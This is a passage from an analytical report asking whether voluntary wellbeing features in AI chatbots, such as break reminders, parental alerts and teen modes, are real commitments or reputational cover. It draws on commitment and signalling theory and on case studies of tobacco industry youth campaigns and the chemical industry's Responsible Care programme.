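# Voluntary wellbeing features in AI products as commitment or reputational cover

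## What wellbeing features are and what would make one a commitment

Wellbeing features are functions or policies that AI chatbot companies present as protection against overuse, dependence, distress or self-harm. Examples include reminders to take a break, notices to parents and restricted versions for teenagers. Many of these features began as voluntary measures, meaning that no law required them when the company introduced them, even if a lawsuit or a threatened law prompted them.

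Voluntary measures have a long history outside AI. Cigarette makers, chemical firms, video game publishers, food companies, bookmakers and social media platforms all took steps to limit the harm from their products, or said they did. As with chatbots now, the question was whether these measures committed the company to protecting people or served as reputational cover, a way to reassure the public, courts and lawmakers while business went on much as before.

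The terms "sincere" and "cynical" are too imprecise for evidence to settle whether a wellbeing feature is a commitment or reputational cover. Economists and sociologists developed better terms between the 1950s and the 1990s, in work on house sales, job applicants and executive pay.

### The features a user meets

A break reminder is a message suggesting a pause after a long session. *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) shows an early ChatGPT reminder, a pop-up with a question about whether now is a good time for a break and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". A time limit goes further and shuts the user out after a set amount of use or during set hours. One example is Quiet Hours, which *OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT that refuses to do your kid’s homework* (Keverenge, 2026) lists among the tools for parents.

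Parental controls let an adult link their account to a teenager's and change the teenager's settings. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025), for example, describes controls that would let a parent switch off the chatbot's memory. A parental alert notifies the linked parent when the system detects signs of serious risk in the teen's chats. A crisis referral gives the user a helpline number or points them to other professional help when a conversation suggests danger.

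A teen mode bundles such settings into a version of the product for users under 18, typically with stricter content rules and a chatbot that acts less like a friend or lover. That last restriction matters most for companion chatbots, which people use for an ongoing personal relationship. A teen mode does nothing for a 15-year-old whom the company takes for an adult. Age prediction software is meant to catch such cases by estimating from behaviour whether an account belongs to a minor. Priyadarshini (2026), in *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks*, reported that OpenAI was expanding its use of age prediction in July 2026. Finally, expert councils are groups of outside specialists in fields such as mental health or adolescent development. They need not have any power to decide; OpenAI's council gives advice, but OpenAI makes the decisions and is responsible for them.

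For all of these features, the default, meaning the setting that applies if the user does nothing, matters a great deal. Uptake, the share of eligible people who switch the feature on or receive it, also matters. A parental alert can be excellent software and still reach very few families if a parent has to open an account, send an invitation and wait for a teenager to accept.

### Two readings of the same feature

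There is a case for reading these features as a commitment. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its goal was not to hold people's attention, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. This can also make business sense, because a company that sells subscriptions depends on renewals, and someone who comes to harm, or whose parents lose trust in the product, is unlikely to renew. The company can see users' conversations, which a regulator ordinarily cannot, and it can ship a change in weeks where a legislature may need years. A change need not be discounted because a lawsuit prompted it, since people who run companies can learn from a tragedy. A public promise also gives critics a standard to hold the company to.

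This is a decent argument, but OpenAI writes in the same post that it also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. A person with an unhealthy dependence on a chatbot also comes back daily, so return visits alone can't be used to distinguish usefulness from dependence.

The unfavourable reading starts from cost and control. The company writes the reminder, sets the alert threshold, holds the data on whether either works, and can withdraw both. Its own gains may be large. The feature helps its lawyers argue that it took care, and its lobbyists argue that a new rule is unnecessary (regulatory pre-emption). It also shifts some of the blame onto parents who never switched it on. The timing fits this reading. ABC13 Houston's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) sets the launch beside a string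 of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people. In *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Bonifacic (2026) reported experts' view that the company must prove it can be trusted before such products are given the benefit of the doubt. A weak feature could even be worse than none if parents relax because of it, a worry that the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) calls "false confidence".

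A launch announcement doesn't show whether a wellbeing feature is a commitment or reputational cover, because a company would announce the feature whether or not it was sincere. An outsider therefore has to look for something that only a sincere company would do, or something that makes the company's sincerity irrelevant. Economists have a theory of each, and the theory of the second is older.

### Commitment: making the promise true

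In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956, later chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960), Schelling asked how one person can make another believe a claim about what he will do, and answered that he can make the claim true. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will stop at $16,000. Saying so won't convince her, because any buyer would say it. But he can make an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price, he would gain less than $4,000 from the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather walk away. The seller can see this, so she must either accept $16,000 or keep her house.

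A credible commitment is a promise that outsiders can rely on, whatever the company's intentions, because breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Schelling pointed out that the law counts a corporation's "right" to be sued among its privileges. This right is valuable because lenders would be reluctant to lend to a firm that nobody could sue. A firm can make credible promises because it can be penalized for breaking them. By that standard, an aspiration in a blog post carries little weight compared with a term in a contract.

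Schelling also explained how commitments can fail. The seller might pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. A company that has promised something only to itself can release itself whenever it likes. He also argued that any visible loophole weakens a threat, so its terms should leave as little as possible to judgment. The same applies to promises. "No account under 18 will run for more than two hours a day" leaves far less to judgment than "We will encourage healthy use."

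Commitment also depends on observation, because a company can stake its reputation on a promise only if the public learns both what it promised and what it did. Schelling's example is a 1950 plan, announced by the American agency that ran Marshall Plan aid, to give larger allotments to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. The agency had not fixed the base allotments, so nobody could check afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, which made the plan implausible from the start. A company that promises fewer harmful conversations without publishing how many there were to begin with has the same problem.

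Where reputation is not enough, the parties can add stronger safeguards. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), lists disclosure, auditing, private procedures for settling disputes and "hostages", a term from his 1983 article. A hostage is anything of value that a party stands to lose if it breaks its word.

How valuable must the hostage be? Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives a simple model. One player, the trustor, decides whether to trust. The other, the trustee, then decides whether to honour that trust or abuse it. The trustee receives *P* if the trustor stays away, *R* if he honours her trust and *T* if he abuses it, with *P* < *R* < *T*. Since abuse pays best, she foresees it and stays away, and both end up worse off than they could have been. Let the trustee first put up a hostage worth *K* to him, which he loses if he abuses her trust.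 He will now keep faith if

*K* > *T* − *R*.

For example, the trustor could be a parent and the trustee a chatbot company. If the company would earn $10 million from teen accounts by honouring a usage limit and $14 million by quietly relaxing it, the hostage must be worth more than $4 million. (These and all unsourced figures below are invented.) Schelling's point about observation raises this minimum. If outsiders would notice a breach only one time in four, the company expects to lose a quarter of the hostage, so the hostage must be worth more than $16 million.

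### Costly signals: who would bother?

A hostage works on any company, sincere or not. A costly signal is an action that reveals a company's intent, because a company without that intent would not find the action worth taking. In the classic treatment, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), employers cannot see how productive an applicant is, but they can see schooling. Spence observes that employers can use schooling to identify the more productive applicants only if those applicants find it easier to acquire. If it were equally hard for everyone, all applicants would acquire the same amount and employers would learn nothing from it.

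In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. A quantity *y* of education costs the less productive group *y* and the more productive group *y*/2. Employers pay a wage of 2 to anyone with education of at least *y\** and a wage of 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers don't enrol if 1 > 2 − *y\**, and the more productive ones do if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when 1 < *y\** < 2. Everybody enrols if *y\** is below that range, and nobody does if it is above.

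The same reasoning carries over to companies. Let *B* be the benefit of being believed: milder treatment from courts and lawmakers, say, and more trust from parents. Let *C*ₛ be what a measure costs a sincere company and *C*ᵢ what it costs an insincere one. The measure separates the two when

*C*ₛ < *B* < *C*ᵢ.

In words, being believed must be worth more than the measure costs a sincere company and less than it costs an insincere one. The costs differ because a sincere company also sees a benefit in the measure, either because it cares about the harm avoided or because it expects healthier customers to stay longer. Suppose a hard two-hour daily limit on teen accounts would lose either company $15 million a year. If the sincere company values the benefit at $9 million, its net cost is $6 million, while the insincere company bears the full $15 million. A reminder that users can dismiss with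 a tap would cost either company almost nothing. The table adds a drastic option, closing teen accounts altogether, and shows which companies would adopt each measure at two values of *B*.

| Invented example, $ million a year | Cost to sincere company | Cost to insincere company | Adopters if *B* = 10 | Adopters if *B* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissible reminder | 1 | 1.5 | both | both |
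| Hard two-hour limit | 6 | 15 | sincere only | both |
| Closing teen accounts | 12 | 30 | neither | sincere only |

At *B* = 10, the reminder fails the condition and the hard limit meets it. An outsider learns nothing about the company from the reminder, because any company would add it, but the reminder can still be useful and honest.

The last column shows what happens if a wave of lawsuits doubles the value of being believed. The insincere company now finds the hard limit worth adopting too, so adopting it no longer reveals intent. The argument from timing is therefore partly right. A step that a company takes under heavy pressure is weaker evidence of its intentions than the same step in quiet times, but it is not evidence of bad intentions, because the sincere company takes it too.

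The costs also need checking in each case. If half of all teenagers get round the limit by posing as adults, the insincere company loses only $7.5 million, so at *B* = 10 it will adopt the limit. And where users pay a flat fee, very long sessions use computing power without bringing in extra revenue. A limit might then save the company money, so adopting one would not be evidence of commitment.

In Spence's example, education works perfectly as a signal of productivity even though it does not make anybody more productive. With equal numbers in the two groups and no signalling, everyone would earn 1.5. With signalling, the less productive earn 1 and the more productive net less than 1.5 after paying for their schooling, so everyone is worse off. A company could likewise prove its sincerity by a sacrifice that protects no user.

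### Symbolic adoption

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure, meaning its departments, programmes and written policies, from what its staff do all day. Organisations often adopt structures because courts, professions and public opinion expect them. Using the expected technique "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence", whether or not it works. When the structure interferes with the work, managers let the work diverge from it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Goals become vague, inspections become ceremonial, and performance figures go missing. They remark that hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates.

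Symbolic adoption is this pattern applied to a policy. The organisation announces the policy but largely keeps the practice that the policy should change. A chatbot company would fit this description well if it published how many break reminders it had sent but never how many people then took a break.

Meyer and Rowan insist that the confidence and good faith in such organisations are in no way fraudulent, and that committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. The members of an expert council can therefore be earnest even if the company adopted it symbolically, so their earnestness does not establish whether anything changed.

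Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, studied symbolic adoption at 570 of the largest American corporations over two decades. Shareholders wanted chief executives' pay to depend on long-term performance, and many companies adopted plans to do this, but a substantial number then made little or no use of them. This gap between adoption and use was most common where the chief executive was powerful and where the firm had been doing badly. Early adopters were more likely to intend to use the plans, while later ones may have wanted legitimacy.

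With data on more than 400 corporations over ten years, Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, also found that symbolic steps could bring significant stock market gains and deter more substantive reforms. The second finding is troubling for wellbeing features because it means that an empty measure can do harm by taking the place of a substantive one. Executive pay is very different from teenagers' chats, and it makes the gap between what a firm announces and what it does unusually easy to detect, because a researcher can compare the announced plan with the grants the firm made. For a chatbot, the comparable data are usually on the company's own servers.

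### From coverage to effect

Suppose one had those figures. The effect of a protective feature is then a product of three shares:

effect = share of people covered × share of risky moments detected × share of those in which behaviour changes.

In a hypothetical month, a chatbot's teenage users have 10,000 risky moments. Parents of 20% of the teens have linked accounts, which covers 2,000 of those moments. The system detects half of these, so parents receive 1,000 alerts. Of those alerts, 30% lead to a conversation or a call for help that changes what happens next. Although no single figure looks scandalous, the feature makes a difference in 300 of the 10,000 moments, or 3%.

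Because the shares multiply, the smallest one offers the most room for improvement. Raising detection from 50% to 90% lifts the total from 300 to 540. Making the feature a default, which raises coverage from 20% to 90%, lifts it to 1,350. That figure is probably too high, since parents who never asked for alerts may ignore them more often. If behaviour changed in only 10% of cases, the total would be 450, still above the original 300.

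The share of accounts that are linked can overstate the share of risky moments covered, because the families who link accounts may be the ones with the least to worry about. If teens on linked accounts run into trouble half as often as other teens, linking 20% of accounts covers only about 11% of the risky moments, and the 300 falls to about 170. The third share can also be negative, for example when a teenager who learns of the alerts moves to a chatbot without any.

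If any one step in a wellbeing feature fails completely, the feature doesn't work, however well the other steps perform. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. That is too few accounts to establish a detection rate, but the result shows why the number of linked families is little evidence by itself that the feature works.

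### Motive and effect

None of the three shares depends on why the company acted. Alerts that a firm turns on by default only because its lawyers are worried reach as many parents as they would if the firm had acted out of kindness. A team that cares about its users can ship a reminder that nearly everyone dismisses. Evidence of a company's motives, whether defensive or good, therefore does not show whether a measure worked. Motive is also hard to establish. Schelling thought that an observer can seldom confidently tell a calculated tactic from an intuitive or accidental one, and a company contains many people with different reasons for the same decision.

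Motive still affects whether a measure lasts, so its effect in the first year is a poor guide to its effect in the fifth. Suppose the lawsuits in the table's example end and *B* falls from 20 back to 10. The sincere company keeps its hard limit. The insincere one now pays $15 million for a benefit of $10 million, and it will drop the limit or let it decay unless a hostage or a law prevents this.

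For each case below, beginning with cigarettes, this report gives the step the industry took, the effect researchers measured, and the date public rules took effect. The date matters because once a rule is in force, a company that keeps its promise may only be obeying the law.

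## Low-tar cigarettes and tobacco companies' youth prevention campaigns

In January 1954, soon after researchers linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that they did not believe their products were harmful to health. They also accepted an interest in people's health as "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to help pay for research into tobacco and health and to cooperate closely with public health officials.

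This was an early public promise by a whole industry about its customers' wellbeing, and outsiders could not easily have proved that the companies had broken it. The companies did not say how much money they would commit, and they accepted no penalty for breaking the promise. They did set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, as promised, but according to *Harmful Marketing* (2025), a paper on marketing and health, the committee's purpose was to cast doubt on the evidence that smoking was harmful.

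### Light cigarettes and the smoking machine

Smokers who worried about cancer could also switch to a filtered cigarette or, later, to a "light" or "low-tar" brand. The low tar ratings came from a smoking machine. Under the method the Federal Trade Commission adopted in 1967, the machine takes a two-second, 35-millilitre puff once a minute. Many light cigarettes have tiny holes around the filter, so the machine draws in air along with the smoke and collects less tar.

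People don't smoke like the machine. A smoker who gets less nicotine from each puff can take bigger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply, cover the holes with lips or fingers, or light another cigarette. Researchers call this compensation. Suppose a man smokes 20 regular cigarettes a day just as the machine does, with ten puffs each, and takes in 14 mg of tar per cigarette, or 280 mg a day. He switches to a brand rated at 7 mg. If he now takes 12 puffs of 50 millilitres, he draws 600 millilitres from each cigarette instead of 350, which raises the tar to about 12 mg. With four extra cigarettes he reaches 288 mg a day, and he hasn't covered a single hole. (The figures are invented, and they assume that tar rises in step with the volume of smoke.)

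The US National Cancer Institute's Monograph 13 (2001) found no convincing evidence that changes in cigarette design between 1950 and the mid-1980s had brought an important decrease in disease, either for smokers or for the whole population. It also concluded that many smokers had chosen low-yield brands out of concern for their health, and that the marketing of these brands may have kept some of them from quitting. Any smokers who didn't quit for this reason would have been better off if low-yield brands had not been sold.

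Philip Morris had evidence of compensation by 1980. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Written Direct Examination of Carolyn Levy*, testimony for a later lawsuit, describes the work of a psychologist who joined the company in 1975. Levy monitored how people inhaled from cigarettes with different tar and nicotine levels, and found that some of them changed how they smoked. The company did not let her publish research of this kind. In 1977 her supervisor, William Dunn, approved her plan to test whether rats suffer nicotine withdrawal, and wrote to his own superior that if they did, "we will want to bury it". Levy testified that she had not known of this, and that the company's rules for preserving laboratory research would have made burying the results impossible. Even so, the memo is hard to reconcile with the Frank Statement.

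### Age checks in shops

From the late 1980s, as American lawmakers turned their attention to cigarette sales to minors, the tobacco industry started programmes for shopkeepers. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, launched "It's the Law" in 1990, with decals, buttons and educational materials. Two years later, the Institute's president told state governors that the programme had distributed more than a million items.

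The Surgeon General's report *Preventing Tobacco Use Among Youth and Young Adults* (2012), from the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, summarizes independent studies of the industry's retailer program. In a 1991 study of 156 Massachusetts retailers, only seven were participating. Six of the seven were willing to sell to minors, as were 131 of the other 149. Seven shops are too few to compare rates, but a later study of 480 attempted purchases at 80 stores also found that participating shops were just as likely as others to sell to minors.

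In 1995 Philip Morris made the programme part of a stricter one, "Action Against Access", under which it promised to withhold the fees it paid for shelf space from retailers found selling to minors. The penalty was largely symbolic. After two years the company had penalised 16 retailers, at a time when hundreds of thousands were selling illegally. At least four states sent it lists of convicted retailers, and it did not respond.

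### "Think. Don't Smoke"

In 1998 Philip Morris made Levy head of youth smoking prevention. Its television campaign "Think. Don't Smoke" ran from that year until 2002, and the company said it was aimed at children aged 10 to 14. The advertisements didn't mention addiction or long-term disease. They typically showed young people explaining why they didn't smoke. A second campaign, "Talk. They'll Listen", began in 1999 and urged parents to discuss smoking with their children. The company later testified that its youth prevention department had spent about $100 million a year.

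In February 2000, the American Legacy Foundation, a charity created by the states' 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies, launched a rival campaign called "truth", in which rebellious teenagers exposed the industry's marketing and the number of people its products kill. Farrelly, Healton and colleagues (2002) compared the two campaigns in *Getting to the truth*, an article in the *American Journal of Public Health*, using national telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds. Interviewers reached 3,439 teenagers before "truth" began and 6,233 about ten months into it. The researchers counted teenagers as exposed to a campaign only if they could describe one of its advertisements.

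Farrelly, Davis and Yarsevich's *Getting to the Truth* (2002), the foundation's own account of the surveys, reports that by the second survey 75% of teenagers had seen a "truth" advertisement and 66% had seen one from Philip Morris. Teenagers who recalled "truth" had lower intentions to smoke than those who did not. Those who recalled Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign had significantly higher intentions to smoke and were less likely to want cigarette companies to go out of business.

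This result calls for caution. The foundation that paid for the research also ran the competing campaign and employed several of the researchers, and the response rate was only about 52%. More seriously, a survey taken at one moment can't show whether the teenagers' attitudes came before or after they saw the advertisements. A 15-year-old who is already curious about cigarettes, or thinks well of the companies that make them, may pay more attention to a Philip Morris advertisement and remember it better.

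Following the same pupils over time helps with this problem. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) tracked 16,327 pupils in seven communities between 2000 and 2002. Among nonsmokers who at the start had no intention of smoking soon, those who often saw "Think. Don't Smoke" had 1.76 times the odds of later intending to smoke soon, compared with those who saw it rarely or never. However, the study found no link for its other four measures of intention. Recall of the campaign was not associated with starting to smoke, and among pupils at low risk it was associated with somewhat stronger anti-smoking attitudes.

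These results weaken the claim that the advertisements led children to smoke, but they offer little sign that the campaign prevented smoking. Pupils who often saw "truth" advertisements, by contrast, had about a quarter lower odds of starting. However, more than half of the original pupils had dropped out of the study by the end, and the measure of exposure still relied on what the remaining pupils remembered.

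Henriksen, Dauphinee and colleagues (2006) avoided the problem of memory by running an experiment. In *Industry sponsored anti-smoking ads and adolescent reactance*, they randomly assigned 832 pupils at a California high school to watch five tobacco company advertisements, five from the foundation or five about drunk driving. Intentions to smoke did not differ between the groups, but the pupils who saw the industry's advertisements afterwards had more favourable views of tobacco companies. Since the foundation's advertisements did not change intentions either, one sitting may be too short to do so.

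### The advertisements aimed at parents

*Effect of Televised, Tobacco Company–Funded Smoking Prevention Advertising* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006) used television ratings rather than viewers' recall to estimate how often the average young person in each of 75 American media markets had seen the industry's advertisements over four months. The researchers matched these estimates to school surveys of 103,172 pupils in grades 8, 10 and 12, taken from 1999 to 2002. Their models allowed for cigarette prices, smoke-free laws, other anti-smoking advertising and pupils' backgrounds.

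Advertising aimed at young people had little relation to the outcomes measured, except for slightly stronger intentions to smoke among eighth graders (odds ratio 1.04). The results for advertising aimed at parents were worse. The table shows them for grades 10 and 12 (mostly ages 15 to 18).

| Outcome, per additional viewing of a parent-directed advertisement | Odds ratio | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
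| Seeing smoking as harmful | 0.93 | 0.88–0.98 |
| Approving of smoking | 1.11 | 1.03–1.20 |
| Intending to smoke in the future | 1.12 | 1.04–1.21 |
| Having smoked in the past 30 days | 1.12 | 1.04–1.19 |

An odds ratio of 1.12 is a modest difference. If 20% of older pupils in a market smoked, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.12 gives odds of 0.28, or about 22% of pupils. That difference of two percentage points would still mean about 20,000 more smokers per million pupils.

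Wakefield and colleagues suggest that older teenagers, who want to be independent, reject a message that treats their parents as the authority. This is plausible, but their design can't confirm it, or even that the advertisements caused the difference. They knew how much advertising each market received but not which pupils watched it, and markets with more advertising may have differed in ways the models didn't account for. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, points to a 2005 study that used the same method and found state-run campaigns effective at reducing smoking, which suggests that the method isn't biased against anti-smoking campaigns in general.

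### The companies' defence and their documents

In MediaPost's *Philip Morris Strikes Back Over Ad Criticism*, Howard Willard, then head of Philip Morris's youth prevention department, defended the company's approach, saying that academic research supported it. The company had interviewed more than 13,000 children and parents, and it broadcast an advertisement only if at least 90% of the children interviewed could identify an anti-smoking message. It also claimed part, but not all, of the credit for a 22% fall in youth smoking over four years.

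The testing measured whether children understood the message, but a child can understand "don't smoke" and still ignore it. The fall in smoking doesn't show whether the campaign worked either, because state campaigns and the "truth" campaign were running during the same years. When company witnesses had to defend the campaign's effectiveness in court, they mostly cited how many children had seen it. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services contrasts this with the company's very detailed evaluations of its other marketing.

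To its credit, Philip Morris pulled the "Think. Don't Smoke" television advertisements in September 2002 (Myers, 2002, *Philip Morris' Termination of Ineffective 'Anti-Smoking' Ads Is Positive Step*), a few months after the foundation released its findings. It kept the campaign for parents, but withdrew that from television too after Wakefield's study appeared in 2006. In both cases, the company acted only after outside researchers had produced the evidence.

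Documents released in litigation show that some executives wanted the youth programmes to head off restrictions on marketing and sales. *“Don't smoke,” buy Marlboro* quotes a 1995 warning by Ellen Merlo, a senior vice president at Philip Morris, that the company faced "severe marketing restrictions" unless it quickly projected a sense of responsibility about young people's access to cigarettes. Anne Landman and Stanton Glantz found the company's criteria for a successful youth programme in its files. Youth Today's *Tobacco Industry Youth Smoking Prevention Programs* (2002) reports that one was a fall in the number of bills and laws "restricting or banning our sales", and another was the adoption of laws that suited the industry.

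Lawyers obtained these documents to win cases, and a manager asking for a budget has reason to stress a programme's political benefits, so the documents don't prove that everyone in Levy's department was insincere. But a company that judges a youth programme by the number of bills defeated has little reason to find out whether fewer children smoke. Levy testified that the aim was to delay smoking until 18, according to HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*, which means the company could count a new 18-year-old customer as a success.

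The amount spent on the campaigns doesn't make them a credible signal of commitment. A hundred million dollars a year is a lot for a prevention programme, but the major cigarette companies together spent $15.1 billion on marketing in 2003. Defeating even one serious restriction on sales could have repaid the cost of the campaigns.

Lobbyists openly used the programmes to try to pre-empt regulation. In 1996 the Tobacco Institute argued that federal limits on cigarette advertising near schools were unnecessary because "We Card", another industry programme for shops, was "now making a measurable difference". The following year it credited the coalition behind "We Card" with helping to pass "reasonable" state laws on sales to minors. In practice, these laws barred towns and counties from passing stricter ones. Nobody can say how many rules would have passed without the programmes.

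### Settlement, ruling and statute

Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from 1971, but wider limits came only after the states sued. In the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, the companies agreed with 46 states to pay $206 billion over 25 years and to limit their marketing, including bans on advertising aimed at young people and on billboards. Unlike the Frank Statement, the agreement was a contract that states could enforce in court. Federal regulation took longer. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco, which ended the agency's attempt to restrict advertising near schools.

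The Department of Justice sued the companies under racketeering law in 1999. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had deceived the public for decades. According to *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*, she ordered them to publish corrective statements on five subjects, including the fact that light and low-tar cigarettes do not significantly reduce harm. After years of appeals, the statements first appeared on television and in newspapers in November 2017. *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements* reports that they began appearing in cigarette packs a year later.

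Kessler also ordered the companies to stop using words such as "light", but a higher court suspended that order during the companies' appeal. In June 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA authority over tobacco and banned "light", "low" and "mild" as descriptions of cigarettes from June 2010. Philip Morris renamed Marlboro Lights "Marlboro Gold".

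## Industry codes in chemicals and video games

Philip Morris alone decided which shops to penalise for selling cigarettes to minors. When a trade association writes a code for a whole industry, each firm has a stake in how the others behave, because one firm's scandal can damage them all. The chemical and video game industries both tried such codes, with very different amounts of outside checking.

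### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and a leak at the company's pesticide plant in West Virginia followed. The whole industry's reputation suffered, and the share of the public with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls showed that most people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies.

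The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1988. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), the association hoped to improve the industry's image and expected stricter regulation. Every member had to take part. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

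These practices concerned procedures rather than results. The code on pollution, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each firm set its own target. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could comply by phasing out a solvent or using less paper in its offices.

Members graded their own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. The association's stated policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the programme, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled one. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association was restrained partly because antitrust rules limit how far competitors may punish one another.

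### Why dirtier firms joined

A code with no entry test and no expulsions can attract the wrong members. Economists call this adverse selection. The standard example is an insurer that charges everyone the same premium and ends up with the sickest customers. Responsible Care also offered a kind of insurance, because after an accident a member could argue that it had followed accepted practice.

Suppose this argument would save a firm $20 million in damages and lost goodwill after an accident. A clean firm with a 1% chance of an accident each year would gain $200,000 a year on average, while a dirty firm with a 5% chance would gain $1 million. If membership costs $500,000 a year, only the dirty firm joins. Membership is then a costly signal in reverse, and an outsider who took it as a sign of good conduct would pick the worse firm. A demanding standard would prevent this. If members also had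 to meet an emissions limit that would cost the dirty firm $2 million a year, that firm would lose money by joining just for the cover.

Large, well-known firms had a reason to join, as dirty firms did. They have a lot to lose when the industry's reputation falls, so they may pay for improvements even if others won't. King and Lenox found that members in 1990 tended to be bigger than other chemical firms and better known, as measured by which names and brands business students recognised. Members also tended to pollute more than other firms once the researchers had allowed for plant size and line of business.

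Another danger is moral hazard, which arises after a firm has joined. If membership reduces the pressure on the firm and nobody inspects its plant, the firm may make less effort than before. This is one way that adoption can become symbolic.

### Pollution at members' plants

Researchers could test Responsible Care only because American law has, since 1987, required factories above a certain size to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency for its Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's yearly emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above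 or below the prediction.

Members' scores improved more slowly than those of other firms. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that method can detect an effect only through firms that joined or left the programme during the period, and few did. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it.

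The industry's emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but this is not evidence that Responsible Care worked, because after 1990 members kept improving at about the same rate as before while non-members began to improve faster.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, more directly addressed the problem that firms choose whether to join. If the firms that join are the ones that find it hardest to clean up, a simple comparison of members and non-members makes the programme look worse than it is. The researchers therefore looked for factors that influence a company's decision to join but don't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but it would not by itself change what Dow emits in Louisiana.

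In a study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of reductions.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. In an earlier draft covering fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found an increase in pollution relative to plant size only in some versions of the model, and estimated it at 7–9%. Before adjustment, the draft's figures showed members' air pollution relative to size falling faster than non-members', by 11.8% a year against 2.6%. The unfavourable result therefore depends on the adjustments, which rest on assumptions that could be wrong. For example, a company that is careless in one state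 may be careless in another too. Still, neither King and Lenox nor Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found, after adjustment, that the programme reduced pollution at the average member's plant.

Responsible Care may have done more for safety. Estimates for the same years suggest that membership prevented about 0.7 to 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. Perhaps firms needed less policing on safety because an explosion is hard to hide and expensive for the company itself.

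### The auditors arrive

In 1996 the association added voluntary peer review, which examined firms' management systems but not their emissions levels. In 2002 it announced compulsory certification by independent auditors. When a reporter asked about King and Lenox's findings that year, the industry said that a modernised system had replaced the old codes, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

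Certification began in 2005, and all members had to complete their audits by the end of 2007. In the published version of their study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare emissions at members' plants with those at other chemical plants before and after the change. They found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents either.

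A firm had to show the auditors a management system and some progress towards its goals, but nobody set a level of emissions that it had to reach. This makes the result less surprising for anyone who thinks that a code mainly needs an outside auditor. Audits of this sort can still help. Vidovic and colleagues describe two relatively careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut their pollution more than uncertified ones.

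Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, also added less to existing law over time. The share of its required activities that laws and regulations covered rose from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002.

### Ratings for violent video games

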